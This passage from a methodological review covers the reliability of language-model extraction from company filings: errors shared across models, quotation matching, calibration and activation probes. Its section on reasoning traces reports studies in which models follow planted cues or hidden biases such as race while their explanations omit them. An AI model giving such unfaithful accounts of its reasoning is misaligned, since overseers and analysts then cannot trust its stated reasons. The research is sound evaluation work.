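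Two researchers using the same answers from the same model could therefore report opposite findings on whether companies exposed to shocks had more or less debt trouble. The coefficient's sign reversed for all four models, but the change was clearly larger than chance only for the two Gemma models. For Qwen, the coefficient moved only from −0.2 to +0.3.

The positive result is less reliable than it looks in the table. With the broadest rules, the regression had only 948 unflagged filings to compare with 7,916 flagged ones. The leftover label also seems to include companies' own problems. When two other models checked a sample of the records, each rejected 17 of the smaller Gemma model's 68 leftover records because the event wasn't economy-wide or industry-wide. Labelling a company's own losses as an economic shock would probably produce a link between shocks and debt trouble.

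Gun tested this by removing leftover records that mentioned terms such as "default" or "bankruptcy". Gun also dropped filings with almost no risk-factor text and adjusted for the length of the other sections. After these changes, the gap between the narrowest and broadest rules fell from 8.2 points to 3.1, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

Two rules can also flag nearly the same number of filings but not the same filings. In the risk factors of Unified Western Grocers, the larger Gemma model found only a shock with the leftover label. In the MD&A, it found a named shock, a $1.3 million expense related to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a 2002 law on financial reporting. Reading the MD&A therefore changes the company from 0 to 1 if only named events count, but leaves it at 1 if all labels count.

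For that model, reading the two extra sections added 15.0% of filings when only named events counted and 15.8% when all labels counted. Although these totals are close, only a third of the filings added under either rule were added under both. A study of how share prices react to shocks would therefore cover largely different companies depending on which rule it used.

These rules can't fix wrong answers, and there may have been many. The two checking models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, accepted between 25% and 44% of the sampled records, depending on the model and the group of records. They used a stricter definition than the original prompt, which required, for example, that the shock had already affected the company. But Gun estimates that only about 45% of the records would pass even under the prompt's wording. Gun didn't check these results against human coding, so the true share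 could be quite different.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

Researchers often run several models, accept the answers the models agree on and send the rest to a person. This works well if the models make different mistakes. But all of Gun's models used the same passages, prompt and checks, so a bad rule could lead them all to the same wrong answer.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* explains the problem by dividing each model's output into three parts:

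output = truth + shared error + model-specific error

The shared error is the part that is the same for every model in the comparison, whether it comes from a rule or from a mistake they all make. Subtracting model B's output from model A's removes both the truth and the shared error:

A − B = A's specific error − B's specific error

Suppose the software gives two models only the first debt line on Harrow's balance sheet, which excludes the $37.4 million due within a year. Model A returns $412.6 million. Model B swaps two digits and returns $421.6 million. The true figure is $450.0 million, so the shared error is −$37.4 million and B's specific error is +$9.0 million. Comparing the answers reveals the $9.0 million error but not the larger one. If B had copied the figure correctly, the models would have agreed while both were $37.4 million too low.

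For yes-or-no answers, an error flips the answer instead of adding to it, but the shared part still cancels. One filing in Gun's sample is a good example. A loan contract attached as an exhibit bars the company from letting its leverage ratio, a measure of its debt burden, rise above 4.00 to 1.00. The body of the 10-K doesn't give the limit. A study that shows its models only the body will get this result:

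| | Truth | Shared error | Answer from each model | Models that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body only | Yes | Flips the answer | No | 4 of 4 |
| Body and exhibits | Yes | None | Yes | 4 of 4 |

The four models agree perfectly in both rows, but all of them are wrong in the first. Adding more models wouldn't help in the body-only case, because none of them would be given the contract.

### Counting the exhibits

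Gun's models had read the loan contracts attached as exhibits, in separate passages. Gun could therefore compare the two versions by either counting or ignoring the models' answers about the exhibits. Ignoring those answers has the same effect as never showing the models the exhibits.

From the body of the filings alone, each model found a numerical debt limit in about 20–22% of filings. These percentages are weighted to represent all eligible filings. Including the exhibits raised each model's rate by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Any two models disagreed on about 5–6% of filings, but including the exhibits changed that share by at most 0.30 points.

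The share of filings with unanimous answers barely moved, from 89.2% to 88.9%, because the models mostly changed their answers together. Of the 601 filings for which at least one model's answer changed, 310 went from four "no" answers to four "yes" answers. A reviewer who checked only disagreements would have seen none of those 310 filings under either rule.

The choice of whether to count exhibits also affected a historical trend. Between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025, the share of filings with a debt limit seemed to rise by about 13 percentage points when only the body counted, but by less than 8 when exhibits counted too. Early filings more often had a loan contract attached, and their limits were more likely to appear only in that contract. A researcher who looked only at the body would therefore overstate the growth in disclosure, whichever of the four models they used.

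Correcting for chance agreement doesn't solve the problem. When Gun counted the exhibits, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.822 to 0.834, while Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, fell from 0.912 to 0.906. Both changed mainly because "yes" answers had become more common, not because the models had become more or less consistent.

Some shared rules affect disagreement. One of Gun's rules discarded a limit if the model had tagged the contract as something other than debt, such as a capital requirement for banks. The models often tagged the same clause differently, so switching off this rule reduced disagreement by 1.7 to 2.9 points. It also uncovered 56 filings in which all four models had tagged a limit as something other than debt. The models that later read those filings in full found a debt limit in every one.

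### Limits that all four models missed

The only way to find shared errors is to go back to the filings. Gun had two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read 420 filings in full, including the attached loan contracts. The sample covered filings on which the four original models had agreed as well as those on which they hadn't:

| Answers of the four original models | Filings read | Filings with a debt limit |
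|---|---|---|
| All "yes" | 140 | 138 |
| Mixed | 60 | 48 |
| All "no" | 220 | 16 |

Unanimous "yes" answers were almost always right and were more reliable than unanimous "no" answers. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn and adding 50 known misses from the contract-tagging test, Gun estimates that 5.2% of the unanimous "no" answers were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 9.2%.

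Most filings have no debt limit, so a 5% error rate among the "no" answers means missing many of the limits a researcher is looking for. Gun estimates that all four models missed the same filings, about one in eight of those with a limit, so combining every "yes" from any model would find only about 88% of them. A popular statistical method for combining labels, which estimates each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, put the chance that a unanimous "no" was wrong below 0.01%.

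All 16 misses in the sample came from rules that the models shared:

| Cause | Misses |
|---|---|
| The prompt didn't ask for that type of limit | 8 |
| The software didn't select the passage | 5 |
| The limit was a formula, and only plain numbers counted | 2 |
| The quotation crossed a page break and failed the check | 1 |

In the page-break case, all four models found the limit, a minimum interest coverage ratio of 2 to 1, but the software discarded all four answers. A better prompt and better software might have prevented most of these misses, but better models wouldn't have.

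The 5% estimate depends on a broad definition of a debt limit, which includes thresholds that trigger a condition and dividend limits tied to a financial measure. If only ordinary limits that a borrower must meet at regular intervals count, the estimate falls to about 1%. Some of the errors therefore come from differences between the researcher's definition and the prompt, a common problem when a short prompt replaces a detailed definition.

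Models, rather than human coders, also judged the source filings. The two readers agreed on 410 of the 420, and Gun settled the other ten. As a further check, Gun labelled 40 clauses without seeing the models' verdicts. Thirty of these had a settled answer. Gun's label matched it for 24 and differed for two, and Gun was undecided on the other four. This result is reassuring, but the test was small and Gun had also designed the study.

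The readers did not rely on the original rules because they had the full filings and a direct question. But if both overlooked the same limit, the filing would look like a correct "no", and the true error rate would be higher than 5%. Agreement between the readers therefore has the same weakness as agreement between the four models they were checking. Gun found a similarity between models and people on a separate task, but this doesn't remove the concern, because on six of 100 items the two models agreed on one label while two human readers agreed on another.

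### Random errors and shared errors in statistics

These results are compatible with Wang and Wang's simulation, in which switching from one run to another rarely changed a statistical conclusion. The simulation measured random variation, and switching runs can't reveal an error that is present in all of them.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a researcher has 500 filings from 2005 and 500 from 2025, and 30% of the filings in each year state a debt limit. Two sets of labels could both be 95% accurate but give different trends:

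| Errors in the labels | Limits found, 2005 | Limits found, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss one limit in six at random in both years | 25% | 25% |
| Miss one limit in three in 2005 (in exhibits) and none in 2025 | 20% | 30% |

The first set understates how common limits are but correctly shows no change. The second set shows disclosure rising by half when it hadn't risen, and collecting more filings would make that false trend look more certain.

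*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says that labels with 95% accuracy can still bias a result by any amount if the errors are related to what the researcher is studying. Even random errors tend to make real relationships look weaker, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). Alex Kim goes further than Wang and Wang, reporting that measures based on a single run can produce unstable coefficients and spurious statistical significance.

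Researchers can correct some of this bias if they have a sample of reliable labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that replaces this sample with at least three imperfect labels for each item. That would save a lot of work, but any such method needs assumptions about how the errors are related. If all four models miss the limit in a filing, their labels are the same as for a filing with no limit, so the labels alone can't distinguish the two cases.

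### Models also make the same mistakes by themselves

The shared errors in Gun's study came mainly from shared rules, but models can also make the same mistakes without them, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

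When models make the same mistakes, a vote among them can do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

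Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli's nine models came from seven families, and the average correlation between them was 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, a thousand similar models would be equivalent to less than 2.6. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas a unanimous answer from nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right almost every time.

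Kohli's main test was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and many of its examples were chosen because people disagree on them. Some of the "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority views. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when the task was to pick the better of two answers.

Choosing models from different companies is the obvious remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement. If each accepts a share p of false statements and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is:

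p² + ρp(1 − p)

Some examples show what matters most:

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are Gorbett and colleagues' averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, respectively. They judged the models by their internal signals instead of their written answers. With one method of reading those signals, both models accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families slightly increased shared errors. In the table, halving the error rate helps much more than mixing families, so accuracy is usually a better reason to choose a model than the company that made it.

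Agreement is still useful evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that answers a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, though the relationship was weak. When at least 80% of attempts by GPT-4.1, an older model, agreed on the answer to a hard science question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Ding also found signs that GPT and Claude models made some of the same confident mistakes.

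None of these tests used company filings, and most of their questions were chosen to be difficult or ambiguous. Shared mistakes may be rarer when a model only has to copy a clearly labelled figure, and they may also depend on the question format. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found almost no science questions that every model got wrong when the questions were multiple-choice, but it found some when the models had to write their own answers on the same material. Questions about filings are usually not multiple-choice.

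### When models disagree about the same text

Different models can also give very different answers when a task leaves room for judgment. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment, integrity and climate risk, using the same text and instructions.

The average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was only 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.32 for integrity. In one Best Buy call, OpenAI's model gave a score of 0.75 for political risk because management discussed import tariffs. Qwen mentioned the same discussion but gave 0.00. The scores differed because the models applied different definitions of political risk.

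The differences also affected the statistical results. When Boustanifar and Mansouri related climate-risk scores to share-price reactions, the coefficient ranged from −0.4 to +0.2, depending on the model, and only Qwen's was statistically significant. The rules were fixed, so this variation came from the choice of model, unlike in Gun's first paper, where applying different rules to the same model answers changed the result.

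Models could disagree even on a precisely defined measure. The lowest correlation, 0.23, was for a simple counting task, dividing the number of specific items in the text (such as names, dates and amounts of money) by the number of words. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth to more than twice the true number. Using the true word counts raised the correlation to 0.47, so it makes sense to leave counting to ordinary software.

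These were inexpensive models from 2025. With two models from 2026, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.61 on the counting task, but only from 0.68 to 0.73 on management's clarity. Averaging the seven original models' scores ranked the calls reliably on ten of the 13 measures, but gave reliable score levels on only five. An average is therefore safer for comparing companies than for applying a fixed cut-off, such as treating every score above 0.5 as high risk.

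Missing text can cause disagreement too. Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, asked twelve model setups 470 questions about financing documents, 20 times each. For 36 questions, the answer key failed a check, mostly because the supporting quotation wasn't in the excerpt the models received. Answers to those questions changed between runs about 26% of the time, compared with 9% for the questions that passed and stayed in the test.

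Gun's models gave the same answer when the evidence was missing, probably because the natural default for a yes-or-no question about a debt limit is "no" when a model finds no limit. A question about an ownership percentage has no such default, so a model may guess. But missing text may not be the main cause of the instability, since Alam supplied better excerpts for ten of the questions and found no clear improvement.

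### Checking the answers that models share

Checking where models disagree is an easy way to find some of the errors. In Gun's debt study, the four models disagreed on about 11% of filings, and 80% of the sampled filings in that group contained a limit. A person who reviewed only the filings where the models disagreed would correct many mistakes but miss every limit that all four models had overlooked.

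Gun therefore recommends reading a random sample of the filings on which the models agree, including both "yes" and "no" answers. If 5% of the unanimous "no" answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 such answers has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Estimating the error rate precisely takes a much larger sample. The reader needs the complete filing with its exhibits, because the passages selected for the models may not contain the answer.

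Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking about a statement and its opposite separately. For example, one question could ask whether Harrow's debt at year end was above $430 million, and another whether it was $430 million or less. If two models accept both statements, they share at least one error. But if both models have seen only the $412.6 million line, they will reject the first statement and accept the second, and their answers will look consistent.

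Researchers can also use stored answers to test the extraction rules before they read any more filings. They can change one rule at a time and count how many filings switch from 0 to 1, and how many switch for every model at once. Gun recommends publishing these counts along with the sections, labels and acceptance rules, and recording failed answers as missing instead of as zeros. Other researchers can then check whether a result depends on a rule that the original study could reasonably have set differently.

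## Explanations, quotations and stated confidence

Published extraction rules help other researchers check a dataset, but someone who asks a model about one filing needs a way to check the answer they get. "Transparency" can mean at least four things that help them do this: a pointer to the source passage, the calculation, the reasons for the answer, and a record of the model, version and settings.

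### Checking one ratio

Harrow Pumps' long-term debt is 3.0 times its operating income. A reviewer might get any of these along with the answer:

| Aid | For Harrow's ratio (amounts in thousands) | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages | Debt of 412,600 and 37,400 on the balance sheet, operating income of 150,000 on the income statement | Whether the figures are in the filing, with the right year, unit and definition |
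| Calculation | (412,600 + 37,400) / 150,000 = 3.0 | Whether the formula and the arithmetic are right |
| Reasons | "Total debt includes the part due within a year" | Whether the stated approach makes sense, though not whether the model followed it |
| Record | Prompt, model version, temperature, date and copy of the filing | Whether someone else can repeat the run |

A reviewer who has the passages and the calculation can confirm the ratio without knowing anything about the model. The model's reasons matter more when the answer is a judgment, such as whether a ratio of 3.0 is dangerous for a company with two large customers.

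The record can't establish that 3.0 is right, but if that answer proves wrong, a firm can use the record to find other answers from the same faulty version. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident log that also covers approvals, so that a firm can reconstruct what changed and who authorised it. Mohsin logged each prompt, answer, token count and time, plus the model version where the system showed one. But Mohsin ran Claude and Gemini through websites that didn't let users set the temperature, so even a full log wouldn't be enough to repeat those runs exactly.

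Calculation is the easiest task to take away from the model. Vinoo Ganesh runs Kepler, a start-up whose product adds a verification layer to financial AI, according to Anthropic's *How Kepler built verifiable AI for financial services with Claude*. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, he proposes letting a model consider which adjustments to EBITDA are appropriate and leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software. He has a product to sell, but this split is sensible, and it gives the reviewer a formula to check.

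*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) argues that most existing systems identify only a claim's source document. It proposes linking every claim to its own evidence, as Luo and colleagues did when checking memos, but tests only an early prototype.

Pointing to the exact words that support a value is much harder than pointing to the right page. *ExtractBench* (2026) gives credit only when both the extracted value and its location are correct. The system that was best at finding the exact words had an F1 score of 84.9% for pages but 46.4% for words. Another system's page score fell from 61.7% on short documents to zero on long ones, which is a serious problem for long filings such as 10-Ks.

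### How software matches a quotation

A quotation is precise enough for software to search the filing for it, but an exact search rejects many genuine quotations. Gun describes a study of ten models in which only 50.6% of quotations from the MD&A matched the filing character for character. The share rose to 95.6% when the software ignored differences in spacing, typography and capital letters.

Many systems therefore clean up a quotation before they accept or reject it. The software behind Gun's dataset of economic shocks works as follows:

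1. It standardises the typography and cuts the quotation to its first 60 words.
2. If the result isn't in the filing, it keeps the longest clause that is, provided the clause has at least eight words.
3. If there is no such clause, it substitutes the most similar sentence or 60-word excerpt from a single paragraph. The word-level similarity must be at least 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match.
4. If nothing is similar enough, the quotation fails.

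Gun and Liang audited this software and found that it had changed the stored text of 22.0% of sampled quotations from the larger Gemma model and 59.5% of those from Qwen. Gun reports these results in *From Prompt to Variable* and lists the audit, *gTrex*, as forthcoming in the proceedings of the 2026 IEEE Big Data conference.

The percentages overstate the problem. Gun traced the same quotations through the code and found that the software had substituted other text from the filing for only 2.2% of Gemma's and 4.1% of Qwen's. The remaining changes shortened or reformatted the model's own words. But shortening can still do harm. Suppose a loan contract caps a company's leverage ratio at 4.00 but allows 4.50 in the year after an acquisition. If the exception comes after the sixtieth word, the stored quotation will omit it and give the wrong limit for that year.

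Gun and Liang also tested a more careful version of the repair, which blocks a substitution if, for example, it would change a number's sign. It replaced 805 quotations, and two outside readers each judged a random 100 of them:

| Readers' verdict | Replacements |
|---|---|
| Both: the meaning stayed the same | 74 |
| Both: the meaning changed | 7 |
| Both: unclear | 2 |
| The readers disagreed | 17 |

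Between 7% and 26% of the sampled replacements changed the meaning, depending on how one counts the unclear and disputed cases. If 26% of Qwen's replacements in the shock dataset changed the meaning, that would affect about 1% of all its quotations. The true figure could be higher, because that dataset used the version without the safeguards and the readers didn't judge any of its replacements.

Another repair restores missing words instead of choosing a new sentence. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) used web pages to map which hospitals use which software. About one in eleven of its quotations joined two genuine pieces of a page and dropped the characters between them, and the project's code put the missing text back. This seems safer for filings, where the dropped words might be "except" or "not". Whatever the method, readers should be able to see the model's original wording and know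 that it was changed by software.

### Genuine quotations that don't support the claim

A quotation that matches the source can still be poor evidence. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* describes a loan contract that caps a leverage ratio at 4.00 to 1.00. If the company's actual ratio were 2.6 and a model reported it as 4.00, quoting the contract, the software would accept the quotation because it is real and contains the number. But the model would have reported the maximum allowed ratio as the company's actual ratio.

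*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a test on alerts about possible money laundering, scored valid citations and supporting evidence separately:

| System | Valid citations | Evidence supports the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| With retrieval | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| With retrieval and a program that rejects invalid citations | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Retrieval nearly eliminated invalid citations, but a reviewer would still find a fair number of rationales that went beyond their sources.

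In Gun's shock data, the quotations were usually relevant, but the conclusions were often wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 300 records from risk-factor sections and judged that the quotation supported the event 96–99% of the time. However, it accepted the event's label in only about 61% of the records, and it accepted the claim that the event had already affected the company in about 53%. For example, a company may write that a trade dispute could raise its costs, and a model may record that the dispute has already raised them.

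*Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that quotations prevent fabricated evidence but not fabricated inference. The project extracted events from 292,984 8-Ks, the reports that companies file when something important happens between their regular reports. A second model step graded how well each quotation supported its label. That step was given only the quotation from the filing, so it couldn't detect contradictory evidence elsewhere in the document.

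Sometimes the source supports a claim, but the quotation cited for it is incomplete. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined 2,607 medical claims by 14 models that went beyond their cited quotations. For about 94% of them, a search of the guideline sections the model had read found a passage supporting the missing part. Another model judged what counted as support, so the true share may be lower. If the same holds for financial filings, many weak citations can be fixed by adding a second quotation, without changing the answer.

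*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) uses a stricter test. It reports that models often give an incorrect source when asked for one, so its software looks for a small part of the text from which the model gives the same answer when it sees nothing else. This proves that the passage is enough to produce the answer, but not that the model relied on it the first time. For Harrow's total debt, the model could reach the same answer from either the note or the two balance sheet lines, and might also reach it from the unused credit line if it mistook that for debt.

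A quotation cannot directly prove that something is absent. If a model reports that a company has no debt limit, the reviewer has to know which documents the model read and search them again.

### Whether reasons reflect what drove the answer

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. A sensible trace may not show how the model reached that answer, and a faithful trace, which does show this, can still be wrong.

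The most direct financial test of models' explanations uses tables of data instead of filings. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open-weight models predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and finance workers' licence renewals. They then compared the models' descriptions of each input's effect with its measured effect.

To measure the effect, they used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which averages an input's contribution over the different orders in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model puts Harrow's bankruptcy risk at 10% given typical values for debt and profit. The risk is 20% if only the debt is replaced with Harrow's real figure, 6% if only the profit is, and 12% if both are. Debt adds 10 percentage points if it is added first and 6 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 8. Profit lowers the risk by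 4 points if it is added first and 8 if it is added second, so its value is −6. The two values sum to 2 points, which is the total rise from 10% to 12%.

AlMarri and colleagues did this for 250 cases from each dataset and classified each numerical input's effect as positive, neutral or negative. In a separate prompt, they asked the model which of the three it expected. Guessing would be right a third of the time:

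| Model | Agreement, label only | Agreement, with a brief explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

The researchers suggest that the models relied on the names of the inputs, such as "profit", which sounds positive however the model uses the number.

These results are weak evidence about leading models. The models tested were small and predicted poorly. The best had an average AUROC of 0.64, where AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing scores 0.5. A model with such weak predictions may not have stable reasons for them that it could report. The question was also ambiguous, since a "positive" impact could mean good news for the company or a higher risk of bankruptcy, and it was about inputs in general rather than a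 particular decision.

SHAP would also be hard to use on a filing because the number of calls to the model grows with the number of inputs. Explaining one loan prediction with 21 inputs took about 440 calls, and a 10-K has thousands of sentences.

Explanations of individual decisions look better on the whole. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they help predict what a model will do in similar cases. But an explanation can be highly misleading. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that someone earned more than $50,000 and cited the person's occupation as the main reason. The prediction reversed when the researchers kept the occupation the same but changed the person from white and never married to Black and divorced. The explanation had not mentioned race or marital status.

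*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for such hidden influences systematically, including in a test where models approve or reject 2,500 invented loan applications. It reports a bias as hidden if changing one characteristic shifts decisions by more than chance would and the model's reasoning rarely mentions that characteristic.

### Planting a cue

The usual test of a reasoning trace plants a cue that shouldn't decide the answer:

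1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with the cue added.
3. Keep the cases where the answer switches to the one the cue suggests.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge that the cue affected the answer.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) used cues such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, or a tag that seems to reveal the answer key. A trace counted as acknowledging a cue only if it gave the cue as a reason for the answer, so merely mentioning the professor wasn't enough.

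For Harrow, the cue might be a note that the credit committee expects the debt ratio to have risen. If the model then changes its answer from "fell" to "rose" and the trace discusses only debt and income, the trace is unfaithful.

The results depend on what one counts. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses two measures. One is the share of cue-following answers whose traces state the decision to follow the cue. The other is the share of all answers that follow the cue without stating it. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 questions with a cue:

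| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | 40 | 4 |
| States the decision to follow it | 10 | 1 |
| Stated, as a share of cue-following answers | 25% | 25% |
| Followed silently, as a share of all answers | 30% | 3% |

Both traces are equally unreliable once a cue has worked, but a user of model B would encounter the problem far less often.

*RFEval* (2026), a study of 12 open reasoning models, found that unfaithful reasoning was widespread and that larger models weren't reliably better. It also found signs that rewarding models during training for answers that software can check may make their reasoning less faithful. This is plausible because such training can reward a right answer whether or not the reasoning before it is faithful.

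Planted cues are artificial, so results from tests that use them may not carry over to ordinary use. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that also found unfaithful reasoning without planted cues, but treats that as a separate question. A model's explanation might mention a strange remark about a professor but omit the model's general preference for famous companies.

Forecasting is the closest case to investment work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) told models to ignore what they knew about past events and compared their forecasts with forecasts made without that knowledge. The gap between the two was largest for reasoning models, even though their reasoning traces looked the cleanest. A trace that never mentions the outcome is therefore poor evidence that a backtest is free of look-ahead bias.

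Nobody seems to have run a planted-cue test on complete company filings. Mohsin's unscored reasoning steps are no substitute, because they came from separate runs and couldn't explain the answers that the raters scored. Researchers could easily turn Asaad and colleagues' study of roles into a faithfulness test. A model that lowers its "neutral" score when it plays a short seller should state that the role affected the score, and researchers could count how often such statements appear.

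### Calibration

A model's confidence might help a reviewer with limited time decide which answers to check first. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about filings. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 48 right (80%). It gives the other 40 with 70% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). The expected calibration error, a standard measure that *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

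0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.70| = 0.11

Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding which answers to check. The model got 74 answers right, so it would have a calibration error of zero if it gave every answer the same confidence, 74%.

Stated confidence is often far too high. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% on tasks with error rates from 3% to 80%. Models were most overconfident on the tasks with the most errors, where a warning would have been most useful.

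The best evidence from filings measures confidence by repetition. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave three small open-weight models excerpts from filings by S&P 500 companies and about 6,100 questions that required a calculation. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further attempts, with some randomness, all matched it:

| Model | Confident answers | Confident answers that were wrong | Share of all errors that were confident |
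|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 23% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 20% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 15% | 13% |

Agreement was informative, since more than half of each model's answers that varied were wrong. But an analyst who rechecked only those answers would have missed 62% of Qwen's errors. Better models would make fewer errors on these questions, though just as large a share of those errors could be confident.

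A score from a separate check may work better. In the 8-K project, a second step graded each event label from 1 to 5, and the share of labels that a judge accepted rose from 12% at the lowest grade to 96% at the highest. The researchers found that this worked much better than asking for a grade during extraction. A user could keep only labels with high grades, but would lose some correct ones.

### Looking inside the model

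Wang also tested whether a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, could reveal errors that repetition missed. The method is a probe, a simple formula trained on answers already known to be right or wrong. If h is the list of activations averaged over the answer's tokens, the probe's score is:

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that right answers tend to get high scores. Wang read the activations about two thirds of the way through the model's layers.

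Among confident answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.68–0.77. The best of the simpler methods, which included using the probabilities of the answer's tokens and asking the model whether its answer was true, scored 0.55–0.63. The probe's advantage was largest for sign errors and for cases where the model used the right figures but the wrong operation.

Part of the score may come from superficial features of the text. In a smaller trial, a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights still scored about 0.63. The probes' scores also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang trained them on one set of questions and used them on another, so a bank would need labelled examples of the kind of question it asks.

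The probe offers a moderate practical gain. If reviewers could check 20% of Qwen's answers, choosing them with the probe would catch 45% of the errors, compared with 37% using the model's own assessments of its answers and 20% choosing at random. Even a perfect ranking would catch only about two thirds of the errors, because there were more errors than checks. With the probe, about one in five unchecked answers would still be wrong.

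A probe needs access to the activations, so customers of hosted models can't build one. A probe can flag a doubtful answer but doesn't explain the mistake. According to Wang, the only earlier study of this kind in finance traced arithmetic errors inside GPT-2 XL, a far older model.

### Guessing and declining to answer

A model that can't find an answer should decline to give one, but its accuracy score doesn't show how often it does. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one might give 24 wrong answers and decline 16 times, while the other gives two wrong answers and declines 38 times. The second is safer for an analyst, who can look up a missing figure but may not notice a wrong one.

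*EconCausal* (2025) removed the context needed to answer questions about how one economic factor affects another, then tested whether GPT-4o, an older model, would detect that information was missing. The model rarely signalled this, choosing "unknown" for only 9.4% of the finance questions, though some of its guesses may have been reasonable.

Telling a model that wrong answers are heavily penalised may not make it decline when it should. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four and declining scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* raised the penalty for wrong answers on three general tests. The models' stated confidence remained about as informative as before, but they didn't use it to decide when to decline. A firm could instead set a confidence threshold in its own software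 and send every answer below it to a person.

### Are checkable sources enough?

Ganesh and Saxena and colleagues rely on evidence that a reviewer can check. This is a strong position for figures, because a reviewer who has the right passages and formula can establish that Harrow's ratio is 3.0, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning would add little. A firm can also measure how often a system fails by testing it on filings with known answers, without understanding how it works.

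Quotations provide weaker support for judgments. No passage in a filing settles whether a share is worth buying or a borrower deserves a loan, and a model can support either view with accurate quotations. A model with good average results can also be relying on an unacceptable reason, such as the applicant's race. AlMarri and colleagues therefore treat the mismatch between the described and measured effects of inputs as a warning sign wherever rules require a lender to justify how it used each input.

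Asking a model for its reasons doesn't make those reasons faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that an explanation deserves credit only after tests that could distinguish it from a plausible rationalisation. Reviewers who trust a fluent but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than those who have no explanation and read the filing themselves.

A reviewer can test a model's stated reason for a judgment by changing the evidence, as Liu and Liu did with serious risks. If a model cites a debt covenant as its reason for selling Harrow, an analyst can replace the covenant with neutral text in a copy of the filing and ask again several times. If the model recommends selling just as often, the covenant probably wasn't the deciding reason, although other reasons may have been enough by themselves.

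## Reliance on model output in regulated work

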